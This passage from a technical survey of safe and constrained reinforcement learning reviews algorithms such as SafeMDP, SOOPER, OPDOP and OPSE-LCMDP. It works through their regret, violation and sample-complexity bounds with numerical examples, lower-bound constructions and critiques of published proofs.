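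Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a 120 by 70 metre height map of Mars, divided into one-metre squares. The simulated rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25°, a rise of 0.47 metres per square. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version that ignored whether the rover could return soon got stuck, and one that ignored the slope limit attempted an unsafe move at the edge of a crater. As with the drone, β_t was fixed at 2, and Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the kernel to make exploration both safe and useful.

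### Faster exploration with local averages

The time to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each state. Each new measurement changes only the averages of nearby states, so an update takes constant time. The paper's algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, first explores much as SafeMDP does, then maximises reward within the certified states. It requires known transitions, a Lipschitz constant and the noise level, but no RKHS norm.

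With high probability, the algorithm never visits an unsafe state. The error of an average over n measurements is at most Lλ plus a noise term that shrinks as about 1/√n. If N measurements reduce this error bound to a target β̄, exploration ends after at most D · S · N steps, where D is the largest shortest-path distance between any two certified states. The resulting policy's total discounted reward is then within 2β̄/(1 − g) of that of the best safe policy, where g is the discount factor.

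With the settings from the 20 × 20 grid test (L = 0.08 and λ = 1), a target of β̄ = 0.1 gives N = 97. If the whole grid is safe, D is 38 and the bound is about 1.5 million steps. With g = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the guaranteed policy may fall short by 20 out of a maximum of 100. Collecting more data doesn't change Lλ, which is 0.08, so this gap can't fall below 16 without a smaller λ.

The proof of the step bound has a gap because it assumes that every state the learner selects still has an error bound above the target. But the algorithm selects from possible expanders first, and their error bounds may all be below the target while those of other certified states are not. Choosing one of those other states in that case would fix the problem.

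CoLSAFE-MDP explored a 40 × 40 map of Mars in 0.79 seconds with no safety violations. SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds and had one violation. Murali and colleagues also report 1,979 certified states for CoLSAFE-MDP and 674 for SNO-MDP, but the map has only 1,600 squares, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct states. They acknowledge that CoLSAFE-MDP needs more measurements than SNO-MDP.

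### Falling back on a prior policy

If the transitions are unknown and the states are continuous, the learner can't list the certified states or check that it has a path back to them. Two further methods from 2026 instead start from a safe policy, as the CMDP algorithms with baselines do, and limit the expected cost of each episode.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) presents SOOPER, which can switch to a safe policy mid-episode. This policy, called the policy prior, may come from a simulator or old records. Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the prior afterwards, then compares the sum with the limit. With a limit of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, it takes the action if the estimate is 0.5 but follows the prior if the estimate is 0.7.

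The learner plans new behaviour in a learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the prior policy would take over. The learner then receives the prior policy's worst-case reward, so it looks for safe behaviour that earns more. A bonus for uncertain states and actions makes it explore.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode and regret is of order Γ^(7/2) · √K, where Γ is an information gain like γ_t. The regret is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than K^(1/7), which is 3.7 at K = 10,000. The theorems require known smoothness constants for the environment and assume that, from every state, the prior's expected future cost is no higher than the optimal policy's. This is a much stronger assumption than the prior being safe at the start.

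In a test with a real remote-controlled race car, SOOPER had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs, it earned about twice the prior's reward and stayed within the cost limit throughout. It modelled the car with neural networks, so the theorems don't directly apply.

### Checking a policy on many sampled models

SOOPER adds a penalty to the cost to cover errors in its model. With a discount factor of 0.99 and four state coordinates, the theorem's penalty multiplies the model's uncertainty by 297, before several other factors. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents SBSRL, an algorithm meant to be less cautious. It draws M possible versions of the environment from a Gaussian process and accepts a policy only if it meets a slightly tightened limit in all of them. It requires each policy to collect enough information instead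 of adding an exploration bonus, so it explores only when the most rewarding policy would collect too little.

The safety proof requires at least one sample to be close to the real environment. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − e^(−m(B²/2 + φ))),

where m is the number of state coordinates, B now bounds the norm itself, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. At B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, one coordinate requires 443 samples and four require about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but the guarantee doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

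With enough samples, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, and SBSRL finds a near-optimal policy after finitely many episodes. The user must know B and have a policy that stays below the limit by a fixed margin in every environment that is plausible at the start.

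## Large state spaces and function approximation

A robot with 40 on-off sensors has 2⁴⁰ possible states, about a trillion. With A = 5, H = 10 and N = 2, OptCMDP's bound of H²√(SNAK) falls below the largest possible regret only after about 10¹⁵ episodes, or about 32 million years at one episode per second. Better constants wouldn't help much, because a learner that keeps separate estimates for every state has no data on a state until it gets there, and this robot will rarely see the same state twice.

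Function approximation lets the learner apply what it observes in one state to other states. The theorems in this section describe each state and action by D known numbers, called features, as in the linear bandits discussed earlier. Their bounds grow with D instead of S.

### Two linear models

In a linear MDP, every state-action pair has a known feature vector φ(s,a), and

P_h(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s′),

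where μ_h(s′) is an unknown vector for each next state. Mean rewards and costs are also linear in φ(s,a).

Suppose D = 3 and a state-action pair has the features 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the simplest case, its next state comes from one of three distributions with these probabilities. The learner knows the probabilities but not the distributions. It doesn't need to learn the distributions in full, which would be impossible with infinitely many states. Under any policy, the pair's expected future reward is 0.5v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃, where v₁, v₂ and v₃ are the average future rewards under the three distributions. So D numbers per step determine the value of every state and action, and the same is true of costs.

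A linear mixture MDP (or linear kernel MDP) reverses what is known:

P_h(s′|s,a) = ψ(s,a,s′)ᵀθ_h.

A learner might have three simulators of a robot, each for a different floor surface, and know that the real floor behaves like a weighted mixture of them. The learner knows each simulator's predictions ψ but not the D = 3 weights θ_h.

Both models include every finite environment if D is large enough. A linear MDP needs one feature for each state-action pair, which is 50 in the ten-state environment, and a linear mixture MDP needs S²A, or 500. Neither model contains the other in general, so comparing their bounds at equal D doesn't establish which method is better for a given environment.

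### The confidence ellipsoid

Without features, the confidence radius depends on how often the learner has tried an action. With features, it depends on how much data the learner has in the same direction. After observing outcomes y_j at features φ_j, the learner computes

Λ = I + Σ φ_j φ_jᵀ and ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ φ_j y_j,

where I is the identity matrix. With high probability, the true weights w lie in the ellipsoid (w − ŵ)ᵀΛ(w − ŵ) ≤ β², which is narrow in directions with plenty of data. The prediction for a feature vector φ is then wrong by at most

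β · √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ).

This expression is the exploration bonus. If D = 2 and the learner has 99 observations at (1, 0) and none at (0, 1), the square root is 0.1 for the first vector and 1 for the second. For (0.6, 0.8), also untried, it is 0.80. If every pair has its own feature, the square root for a pair observed n times is 1/√(1 + n), so the bonus is almost the same as in a table.

If no feature vector is longer than 1, the squares of these roots add up to at most 2D ln(1 + K/D) over K observations. The roots therefore add up to at most √(2DK ln(1 + K/D)), or about 15,000 for D = 10 and a million observations, even if there are infinitely many states. This bound replaces the counting argument from the first section.

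### OPDOP

*Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2020) combines a linear mixture MDP with a Lagrange multiplier. Its algorithm, OPDOP, updates the policy and multiplier much as OptPrimalDual-CMDP does, but first mixes a 1/K share of random actions into the policy so that no action's probability gets too close to zero.

OPDOP evaluates a policy in a new way. Suppose the three simulators predict average future rewards of 4, 5 and 7 after some action. The learner uses these predictions as the action's features. It fits the three weights by regression, using predictions like these to fit the values of the next states it actually reached, and adds a bonus to the resulting estimate. It estimates costs the same way, except that the bonus favours low cost. Both calculations work backwards from the last step.

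Regret and violation are both of order DH³√K. The violation is signed, because Ding and colleagues take the positive part only after summing over episodes. The learner must know a lower bound on the Slater margin ρ to cap the multiplier at 2H/ρ. The bounds don't contain ρ, but their constants presumably grow as ρ shrinks, since the multiplier can then become larger.

With D = H = 10, the regret expression falls below HK after a million episodes, regardless of the number of states. For the ten-state environment, where D = 500, this would take 2.5 billion episodes. Features help only if D is much smaller than the number of entries in the table they replace.

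The running time is of order D²AHK, excluding the time to compute the simulators' predictions. Each prediction is an average over all possible next states, so the user must either have a formula for it or approximate it by random sampling.

### Why a greedy policy breaks the proof

Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2022), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid those averages by assuming a linear MDP. For every past visit, their learner adds the observed reward to its current estimate of the next state's value. It then regresses these sums on the features φ, without estimating the transition probabilities.

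The ellipsoid is valid when the value function is chosen before the learner sees the next state. OPDOP meets this condition because it evaluates each observed next state with that episode's value function, which it calculated from earlier data. The model-free learner does not, because it evaluates all previously observed next states with its latest value function, which depends on them.

The usual solution is uniform concentration. The proof chooses a finite set of representative functions such that every value function the algorithm could produce is close to one of them, then shows that the error bound holds for all the representatives at once. This requires a larger β, which grows with the logarithm of the number of representatives.

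Without a cost limit, this works for a greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest value, because if two sets of action values differ by at most 0.01, so do their maxima. But a constrained learner chooses actions by reward minus λ times cost, and it needs the reward and cost values separately. In the running example, a greedy policy takes the risky action at λ = 1.249 and the cautious one at λ = 1.251. The combined value changes by only 0.001, but the reward drops from 0.8 to 0.3, so a representative with almost the same λ can be a very poor approximation.

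A softmax policy removes the jump by giving each action a probability proportional to exp(α · (Q_r − λQ_c)). At α = 100, the same change in λ lowers the probability of the risky action from 0.51 to 0.49 and the reward by 0.01.

A small α makes the policy smoother but further from optimal. The loss in the combined value is at most H ln(A)/α per episode. β depends on the logarithm of the number of representatives, so it grows only logarithmically with α. Ghosh and colleagues can therefore let α grow in proportion to K. For the running example with K = 10,000, their formula gives α = 289 and a loss of at most 24 over the whole run.

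The regret and signed violation are of order H²√(D³K), and the regret has an additional term of order H²√K/ρ. Compared with OPDOP, this removes a factor of H and adds a factor of √D, which comes from the uniform argument. Tightening the limit brings the signed violation to zero once K is large enough, but increases the regret by another factor of H.

The violation still oscillated in a 200,000-episode simulation of job scheduling because the multiplier oscillated. The simulation had ten states and a separate feature for every state and action, so it didn't show how the method performs in a large state space.

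For continuing problems, *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2023) proves regret and violation bounds of order √(D³T) over T steps, but its algorithm is computationally inefficient. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) allows the rewards in a linear mixture CMDP to change arbitrarily.

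### Limits on every step

The same obstacle appears when the limit applies to each step's mean cost. In 2021, Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang proposed SLUCB-QVI for linear MDPs in which the learner knows one safe action for every state. The algorithm estimates which other actions are safe even under the least favourable weights in the ellipsoid, then takes the safe action with the highest optimistic value.

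*Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) identifies an error in the regret proof. The proof used the uniform argument for unconstrained learning, where the set of available actions is fixed. In the constrained setting, the set of allowed actions depends on the data, so two learners with identical action values can have very different state values.

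The repaired proof applies to star-convex feature sets, which contain the line segment from the safe action to every other action. In the earlier dose example, this means a slightly higher cost estimate lowers the largest allowed dose only slightly. If the only available doses were 0 and 0.5, the same change could rule out the higher dose and reduce the estimated reward from 0.55 to 0.3.

The corrected proof shows that no step exceeds the limit, with high probability, and that regret is of order H²√(D³K)/m, where m is how far the known safe actions lie below the limit.

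In practice, the set of safe actions often has gaps. A car merging at an intersection can wait or accelerate ahead of the traffic, but anything in between may cause a crash. For such sets, Roknilamouki and colleagues introduced NCS-LSVI, which begins with random actions very close to the known safe ones. During this phase, the cost estimates become accurate enough that the set of allowed actions no longer changes abruptly. Regret has the same order as before, plus a term that doesn't grow with K.

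This is the first bound for feature sets that aren't star-convex, but it needs a different assumption about their shape. The learner must be able to vary its action slightly in every direction around the safe one and to scale back any action whose cost is close to the limit. Regret was sublinear in a simulated merging task. At each step, the learner must find the best action in the allowed set, which can be hard when that set is large and irregular.

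#### Unsafe states

These methods assume that every state has a safe action. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) allows states with no safe action. Like SVAE, its algorithm LSVI-NEW works backwards to find actions that lead only to states with a safe continuation. Unlike SVAE, which discovers dead ends by entering them, LSVI-NEW must never enter one.

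The learner must therefore know in advance a set of states and actions within which it can always stay safe, along with some of their costs. It must also know which next states each action can lead to, though not their probabilities. Shi and colleagues show that the second assumption is necessary because a learner that can't rule out an action leading to a dangerous state has to avoid that action forever, even if it is optimal.

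The actions available at one step depend on what the learner knows about the other steps. An action may be safe but unavailable because the learner hasn't yet certified the states that follow. LSVI-NEW therefore adds exploration bonuses for uncertainty about earlier, current and later steps. With high probability it never breaks the limit, and its regret is of order H³√(D³K)/κ, where κ is a safety-related parameter. As written, the algorithm recalculates the sets of safe states and actions before every episode, which takes a lot of computation unless those sets have a simple description.

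Shi and colleagues use the linear mixture model rather than the linear MDP. They argue that every state in a linear MDP is eventually reachable from every other, so no learner could avoid the unsafe ones. That can't be true of all linear MDPs, since they include every finite environment, and some of those have states that a careful learner never reaches.

### Zero violation in every episode

A 2024 method by Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff was the first to go beyond signed violation when the limit is on an episode's expected total cost. It searches for a suitable λ before each episode instead of adjusting λ gradually, and it achieves positive violation of order √K. According to Kitamura and colleagues, its computation grows as K^H, which is 10⁴⁰ at K = 10,000 and H = 10.

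Kitamura and colleagues achieve zero violation in polynomial time with OPSE-LCMDP. The learner needs a baseline policy with a known margin d. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It forms softmax policies from optimistic rewards, pessimistic costs and an enlarged bonus, with λ as the weight on cost.
2. If even the policy for the largest permitted λ exceeds the limit at pessimistic costs, it plays the baseline.
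3. Otherwise, if the policy for λ = 0 meets the limit at pessimistic costs, it plays that policy.
4. If neither case applies, it repeatedly halves the range between a λ that fails this test and one that passes, then plays the last policy that passed.

The softmax lets this search find randomised policies. In the running example with exact values and α = 100, the learner plays the risky action with probability 0.88 at λ = 1.2, 0.50 at λ = 1.25 and 0.12 at λ = 1.3.

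Under the proof's bound, a small change in λ could change the policy's pessimistic cost by up to about (KH)^H times as much, which is 10⁵⁰ in the case above. Trying evenly spaced values of λ would take far too long, but repeatedly halving the range reduces it by a factor of 10⁵⁰ in 166 steps.

As with OptPess-LP, the pessimistic test keeps every episode safe as long as the confidence bounds hold. The learner runs the baseline only while the baseline's cost estimate is too uncertain, and each such episode adds data that reduce the uncertainty. The learner therefore runs the baseline for at most on the order of D³H⁴/d² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. The printed regret bound adds this number without multiplying it by H, the most reward that can be lost in one episode.

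The main regret term is H⁴√(D⁵K)/d. With D = H = 10 and d = 1, it falls below HK only after 100 billion episodes. The main term for the model-free method with signed violation does so after 100,000. In experiments, OPSE-LCMDP had sublinear regret and no violations, while the 2024 method exceeded the limit.

The theorem covers a single cost limit, finitely many actions and a fixed starting state. The search relies on a higher λ making the policy safer. Kitamura and colleagues prove this for exact values and one constraint. With several constraints, λ becomes a vector, and the search can no longer work by halving a range.

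| Method | Model | Violation guarantee | Main regret term | Needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPDOP | Linear mixture | Signed, DH³√K | DH³√K | Bound on ρ |
| Model-free softmax | Linear | Signed, H²√(D³K) | H²√(D³K) | Bound on ρ |
| SLUCB-QVI, corrected | Linear, star-convex | No step over the limit | H²√(D³K)/m | Safe action in every state |
| NCS-LSVI | Linear, some non-convex sets | No step over the limit | H²√(D³K)/m | Safe action in every state, room to vary it |
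| LSVI-NEW | Linear mixture | No step over the limit, despite unsafe states | H³√(D³K)/κ | Safe set, possible next states |
| OPSE-LCMDP | Linear | Zero violation | H⁴√(D⁵K)/d | Baseline policy and d |

### Learning from a simulator

When the learner has a generative model, the kind of simulator that Jiang and Ye assume, only the number of samples it needs matters. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) bounds this number for continuing problems with discounted rewards. H now stands for the effective horizon 1/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor.

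The method first picks a core set of roughly D state-action pairs whose features cover the directions of all the others. It samples only these pairs, then reuses the data while alternating between solving an ordinary planning problem and adjusting λ.

Under relaxed feasibility, where the final policy may exceed the limit by ε, the method needs on the order of D²H⁴/ε² samples, which is within a factor of H of the lower bound for linear MDPs without a cost limit. Under strict feasibility, it needs on the order of D²H⁶/(ε²ρ²) samples. Here the method tightens the limit to absorb its errors, which can reduce the reward by about H/ρ times the tightening. Keeping this loss below ε requires estimates that are H/ρ times more accurate, and therefore (H/ρ)² times as many samples. For D = H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the two expressions equal 100 million and 10 billion.

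"Strict" applies only to the expected cost of a random mixture of past policies, so the policy the user draws may still exceed the limit.

### Neural networks

None of these theorems covers a neural network that learns its own features. They assume fixed features that describe the environment exactly. A network's output is often linear in its last hidden layer, but that layer changes during training. Ghosh and colleagues left learned features and non-linear environments to future work. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs*, which reports signed violation, addresses learned features but still assumes an underlying linear structure. The Gaussian-process methods in the previous section allow curved functions but need a suitable kernel and bounds on smoothness or complexity.

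The assumption of exact linearity matters most for zero violation. Suppose the cost of a dose x is 0.3 + 0.4x², but the learner assumes a straight line and has tried only doses of 0 and 0.3. It measures costs close to 0.3 and 0.336, so it predicts a cost of about 0.42 for a full dose (x = 1). More data at the same two doses narrows the confidence interval around this prediction without correcting the error. Once the interval lies entirely below the limit of 0.5, the learner certifies the full dose as safe, although its true cost is 0.7.

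## Lower bounds on what safety costs

The regret bounds for zero violation all grow as a safety margin shrinks. A better algorithm or a sharper proof might remove this dependence, unless a lower bound rules that out. A lower bound shows that every algorithm that meets some requirement, such as zero violation, has at least a certain amount of regret in at least one environment.

The environment in which a lower bound holds can depend on the algorithm. No single environment can cause regret for every algorithm, because a learner that always plays that environment's best policy has no regret there. An algorithm may therefore do much better than the lower bound in a user's own environment.

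### The two-world method

The usual proof of a lower bound compares two environments that require different behaviour but produce almost the same data. An algorithm's choices depend only on its data and its own randomness, so it must behave almost the same way in both environments, and in one of them this behaviour leads to high regret or constraint violations.

By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two worlds by at most √(I/2), where I is the relative entropy between their data. If an action has a cost of 1 with probability 0.5 in one world and 0.5 + x in the other, and a cost of 0 otherwise, each play adds about 2x² to I. After n plays, the probabilities differ by at most about x√n. With x = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.1, so a learner that is cautious with probability 0.95 in one world is cautious with probability at least 0.85 in the other.

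### A good action that may be slightly too costly

Let the limit be 0.5 and K = 10,000. A good action earns 1 per episode and has a mean cost of 0.5 in World 1 and 0.51 in World 2. A safer action earns nothing and costs 0.4, so ρ = 0.1. The learner knows all of this except which world it is in.

In World 1, the best policy always plays the good action. In World 2, the learner must play the safer action with a probability q that satisfies 0.51 − 0.11q ≤ 0.5, so q must be at least 1/11 (about 9%). A learner with zero violation must play the safer action at least this often in every episode until it can rule out World 2. If it can never rule out World 2, it loses about 909 over the run in World 1, compared with √K = 100.

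The figure of 909 is rough because the learner gets some information about which world it is in. If each cost is 0 or 1, the average of 10,000 costs has a standard deviation of 0.005, so the two possible means are two standard deviations apart by the end. A learner that guessed the world from all its data would still be wrong about 16% of the time. But it might be able to rule out World 2 late in the run.

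Zuo and Stradi close this loophole by shrinking the gap to 1/(8√K), which is 0.00125 here. The probability of any event then differs between the worlds by less than a quarter, even after the whole run. The required share of safer play falls to about 1.2%. In their version, the good action earns only 0.5 more than the alternatives, so the regret in World 1 is at least 62 with probability at least 3/4 − δ. Their general formula, √K/(32ρ), gives a weaker bound of 31.

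The factors √K and 1/ρ have separate causes. A gap of order 1/√K can stay hidden for K episodes, and to offset a gap of x, the learner must play the safer action about x/ρ of the time. Over K episodes this adds up to order √K/ρ. If the safer action had a cost of 0.49 instead of 0.4, the learner in the first version would have to play it half the time.

The example also shows why OptCMDP's bounds don't need to depend on ρ. With the smaller gap, always playing the good action in World 2 exceeds the limit by only 0.00125 per episode, or 12.5 in total, which is √K/8. This is acceptable for a learner whose positive violation may grow to order √K. Stradi and colleagues proved that regret must depend on ρ if violation has to grow more slowly than √K. A learner that may exceed the limit by V in total still has to offset √K/8 − V, and a constant V becomes negligible as K grows. Their result therefore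 also applies to algorithms with constant violation, such as CV-OPS.

In both versions, the best policy in World 1 is exactly at the limit. If the good action's cost were 0.4 instead, the number of plays needed to show that it was safe wouldn't depend on K.

### A baseline with little room

The other unavoidable loss occurs at the start, when the learner must find out which actions are safe. Suppose the baseline has reward 0 and cost 0.49, so d = 0.01. Two untested actions each have reward 1, but one has cost 0.4 and the other 0.7, and the learner doesn't know which is which. Once it knows, it can play the safe one forever with no further regret.

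Until then, its policy has to be safe in both worlds. It does best by splitting its plays of the two untested actions evenly, at an average cost of 0.55. If it plays them with total probability p, its expected cost is 0.49 + 0.06p, so p can be at most 1/6.

In general, the unsafe action in this construction costs 2ρ more than the limit and the safe one ρ less, which gives

p ≤ 2d/(ρ + 2d).

When d is small compared with ρ, this is about 2d/ρ. An action's two possible costs differ by 3ρ, so each play of it yields information of order ρ². The product of these is the information the learner gains per episode, which is of order dρ, so it needs on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes to identify the safe action. If d is at most ρ/4, then p is at most 1/3 and the learner loses at least 2/3 in each of those episodes.

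If costs are again 0 or 1, about 27 plays are enough to tell a mean of 0.4 from one of 0.7 with a 5% chance of error. At p = 1/6, those plays take about 160 episodes. If the baseline's cost were 0.499 instead, p would be at most 2% and the 27 plays would take about 1,400 episodes.

### The theorem, and what earlier bounds left open

Zuo and Stradi combine the two constructions. Suppose 0 < d ≤ ρ ≤ 1/8, δ ≤ 1/16 and K ≥ 1/(dρ). Take any algorithm that, in every environment with these margins, keeps all K episodes within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ. Then some environment with one state, one step and three actions exists in which, with probability at least 3/4 − 2δ, its regret is at least a constant times

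√K/ρ + 1/(dρ).

MA-OPS, which first searches safely for a better baseline, has an upper bound of the same form as the lower bound, apart from logarithmic factors. So no algorithm with zero violation can improve on its dependence on K, d and ρ, except by such factors. The two terms in the bound are equal at K = 1/d², and the weak baseline matters less as runs get longer.

The constants in the lower bound are small. At K = 10,000, d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1, the expression without its constants equals 2,000, but the proof guarantees only that regret is at least about 21. The theorem is therefore useful for judging how regret must scale, but not for predicting its size. It also doesn't show how regret depends on S, A and H, because its environments have a single state and a single step.

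The rewards in both constructions are fixed, so changing rewards do not cause the loss, and the theorem also applies to OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+. Their bounds grow as √K/d, which is larger than necessary when the baseline's margin is much smaller than the Slater margin.

This settles the question left open in the section on bandits. Pacchiano and colleagues' upper bound contained the factor √K/d, but their lower bound contained only √K and a term of order (1 − r₀)/d², where r₀ is the baseline's reward. The new theorem shows that a factor of 1/ρ on √K is unavoidable in the worst case. If the baseline already has the largest possible margin, d equals ρ, so the factor 1/d is necessary. Otherwise the learner can reduce the factor to 1/ρ by finding a better baseline.

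The 1/d² term in Pacchiano and colleagues' lower bound comes from a hard environment in which d = ρ. At d = 0.01 the term is 10,000, but it applies to a case where no policy has a margin above 0.01. It therefore doesn't contradict the 2,000 that MA-OPS needs, ignoring constants and logarithms, when ρ = 0.1. Zuo and Stradi's 1/(dρ) is also 10,000 when ρ = 0.01, and 1,000 when ρ = 0.1.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility

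Some users only need a good policy at the end, for example because all training happens in a simulator. The relevant cost is then the number of samples. Two demands on the returned policy π̂ are common. Both require V_r(π̂) ≥ V_r(π*) − ε with high probability, but they treat the limit differently:

- Relaxed feasibility requires V_c(π̂) ≤ b + ε.
- Strict feasibility requires V_c(π̂) ≤ b.

Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, determined how many simulator samples each demand takes in continuing problems with discounted rewards. Let H again stand for the effective horizon 1/(1 − g), where g is the discount factor. (The paper writes γ for g and ζ for the Slater margin ρ.) Apart from logarithms, the numbers are

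SAH³/ε² for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility.

Finding a policy that is within ε of the optimal reward and violates the constraint by at most ε requires on the order of SAH³/ε² samples, the same as in problems without a constraint. Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and H = 1/(1 − g) is the effective horizon for discount factor g. Allowing no violation multiplies the number of samples by H²/ρ², where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint. With S = 10, A = 5, H = 10, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1, the two expressions are 5 million and 500 million.

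The algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair and uses them to build an estimated environment. It then alternates between solving an ordinary planning problem and adjusting λ. For relaxed feasibility, it loosens the limit slightly so that the best policy stays feasible in the estimated environment despite estimation errors. The estimated problem then always has a margin of order ε below its limit. This margin bounds λ even if the true margin ρ is tiny or zero, so ρ doesn't appear in the first expression.

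For strict feasibility, the algorithm tightens the limit, as the simulator method for linear CMDPs does. The tightening and the error in the cost estimates must both be of order ερ/H. The user doesn't need to know ρ in advance, because it can be estimated within a factor of two using on the order of SAH³/ρ² additional samples.

An earlier method for relaxed feasibility needed S times as many samples. The planner chooses its policy using the same data that produced the estimates, so the errors may be largest for the policy it chose. Estimating every transition probability accurately guards against this, but requires S times as many samples. Vaswani and colleagues instead restrict λ to a finite grid and add small random amounts to the rewards. With high probability, for every λ on the grid, each state then has one action that is clearly better than the others. Slightly different data would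 give the same policy, so the proof only has to cover a small set of candidates. This argument depends on their planner. For a standard linear-programming solver applied to the estimated problem, the known bound again contains S².

### Why strict feasibility needs more samples

The effect appears in a version of the running example with less slack, where the cautious action costs 0.48 and the risky one 0.52, so ρ = 0.02. The rewards stay at 0.3 and 0.8, and the best policy still plays each action half the time and earns 0.55. Suppose the learner knows everything except the cautious action's cost, which it estimates correctly but with a confidence radius of 0.01.

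Under strict feasibility, the learner must allow for the safer action having a cost of 0.49. It can then play the risky action only a third of the time and earns 0.467, a loss of 0.083, which is about eight times the 0.01 uncertainty about cost. Under relaxed feasibility with ε = 0.01, the learner can return the even mixture, because its cost is at most 0.505.

With 95% intervals, reaching a radius of 0.01 takes about 18,400 plays, which is more than enough for the relaxed demand. Reducing the strict loss to 0.01 requires a radius of about 0.0015, and therefore about 780,000 plays.

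Vaswani and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound for many states and actions. Their constraint requires the learner to collect a minimum amount of a second reward. From its starting point, the learner can reach any of S + 1 branches. In each branch, it chooses between a productive state, which yields the first reward but too little of the second, and a resting state, which yields only the second. The learner's action in a productive state affects how long it stays there.

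In the reference world, one known branch is slightly better than the others. In each of SA alternative worlds, a different state-action pair lets the learner stay slightly longer than anywhere else. The longer stay directly adds only about ερ/H to the first reward, which is too little to matter. But it also yields slightly more of the second reward, so the learner can rest less often, which raises the first reward by order ε. A learner that misses that pair therefore returns a policy that isn't good enough.

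Detecting a difference of ερ/H at one state-action pair takes on the order of H³/(ερ/H)² = H⁵/(ε²ρ²) samples of that pair. The learner has to check all SA pairs, which gives the lower bound SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²). The theorem assumes that ε is small and the discount factor is close to 1.

*Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method to m constraints, with an additional factor of m in the sample bound for relaxed feasibility and m³ for strict feasibility. One factor of m comes from the grid of multipliers, because the number of grid points grows exponentially with m and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need fewer samples.

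### Learning the policy without a simulator

A learner in a real environment can't request a sample for any state it likes. It has to travel there, and it might seem that this would make the problem harder. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, prove that it need not. In the episodic setting, their algorithm needs order SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for strict feasibility, where H is once more the number of steps per episode. It works as follows:

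1. It updates its estimate of the transition probabilities for a state, action and step only when the number of visits has doubled, and uses only the data collected since the last update.
2. It adds a bonus to rewards and subtracts one from costs. The size of the bonus depends on how much the estimated future value varies between possible next states.
3. It alternates many times between solving an ordinary planning problem and adjusting λ on a finite grid.
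4. It plays one episode with an equal mixture of the resulting policies.
5. After the last episode, it returns an equal mixture of all the policies it has played.

The rare updates in step 1, like the random changes to the rewards in the simulator method, keep the number of possible estimates small enough for the proof to cover them all.

For strict feasibility, the planner uses the limit b − Δ with Δ = ρε/(2H), which is 0.005 in the ten-state environment with ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1. Leaving out constants, logarithms and small planning errors, the total signed violation after K episodes is at most

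√(SAH³K) − KΔ.

This reaches zero at K = SAH³/Δ² = 4SAH⁵/(ρ²ε²), the order stated in the theorem. Planning takes a lot of computation because, under the theorem's settings, step 3 runs for order H⁶/(ρ⁴ε²) rounds, or about 100 million here.

The relaxed result matches a known lower bound of order SAH³/ε² episodes for learning without a cost limit. For the strict result, Liu and colleagues rely on the lower bound for learning with a simulator, because a simulator can generate whole episodes. But each episode uses H samples, so the argument as printed proves only that order SAH⁴/(ε²ρ²) episodes are necessary. The missing factor of H presumably comes from transition probabilities that differ from step to step, which the discounted model doesn't allow.

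#### Long-run averages

For continuing problems without discounting, the limit applies to the average cost per step. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) again assumes a simulator. Its bounds depend on two quantities, W and B, instead of a horizon. W is an upper bound on the span, which is how much the starting state can change total reward or cost. B is an upper bound on the expected time before a policy settles into the states it will keep visiting.

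| Setting | Counted in | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, with a simulator | Samples | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |
| Episodes, without a simulator | Episodes | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) |
| Long-run average, with a simulator | Samples | SA(B + W)/ε² | SA(B + W)/(ε²ρ²) |

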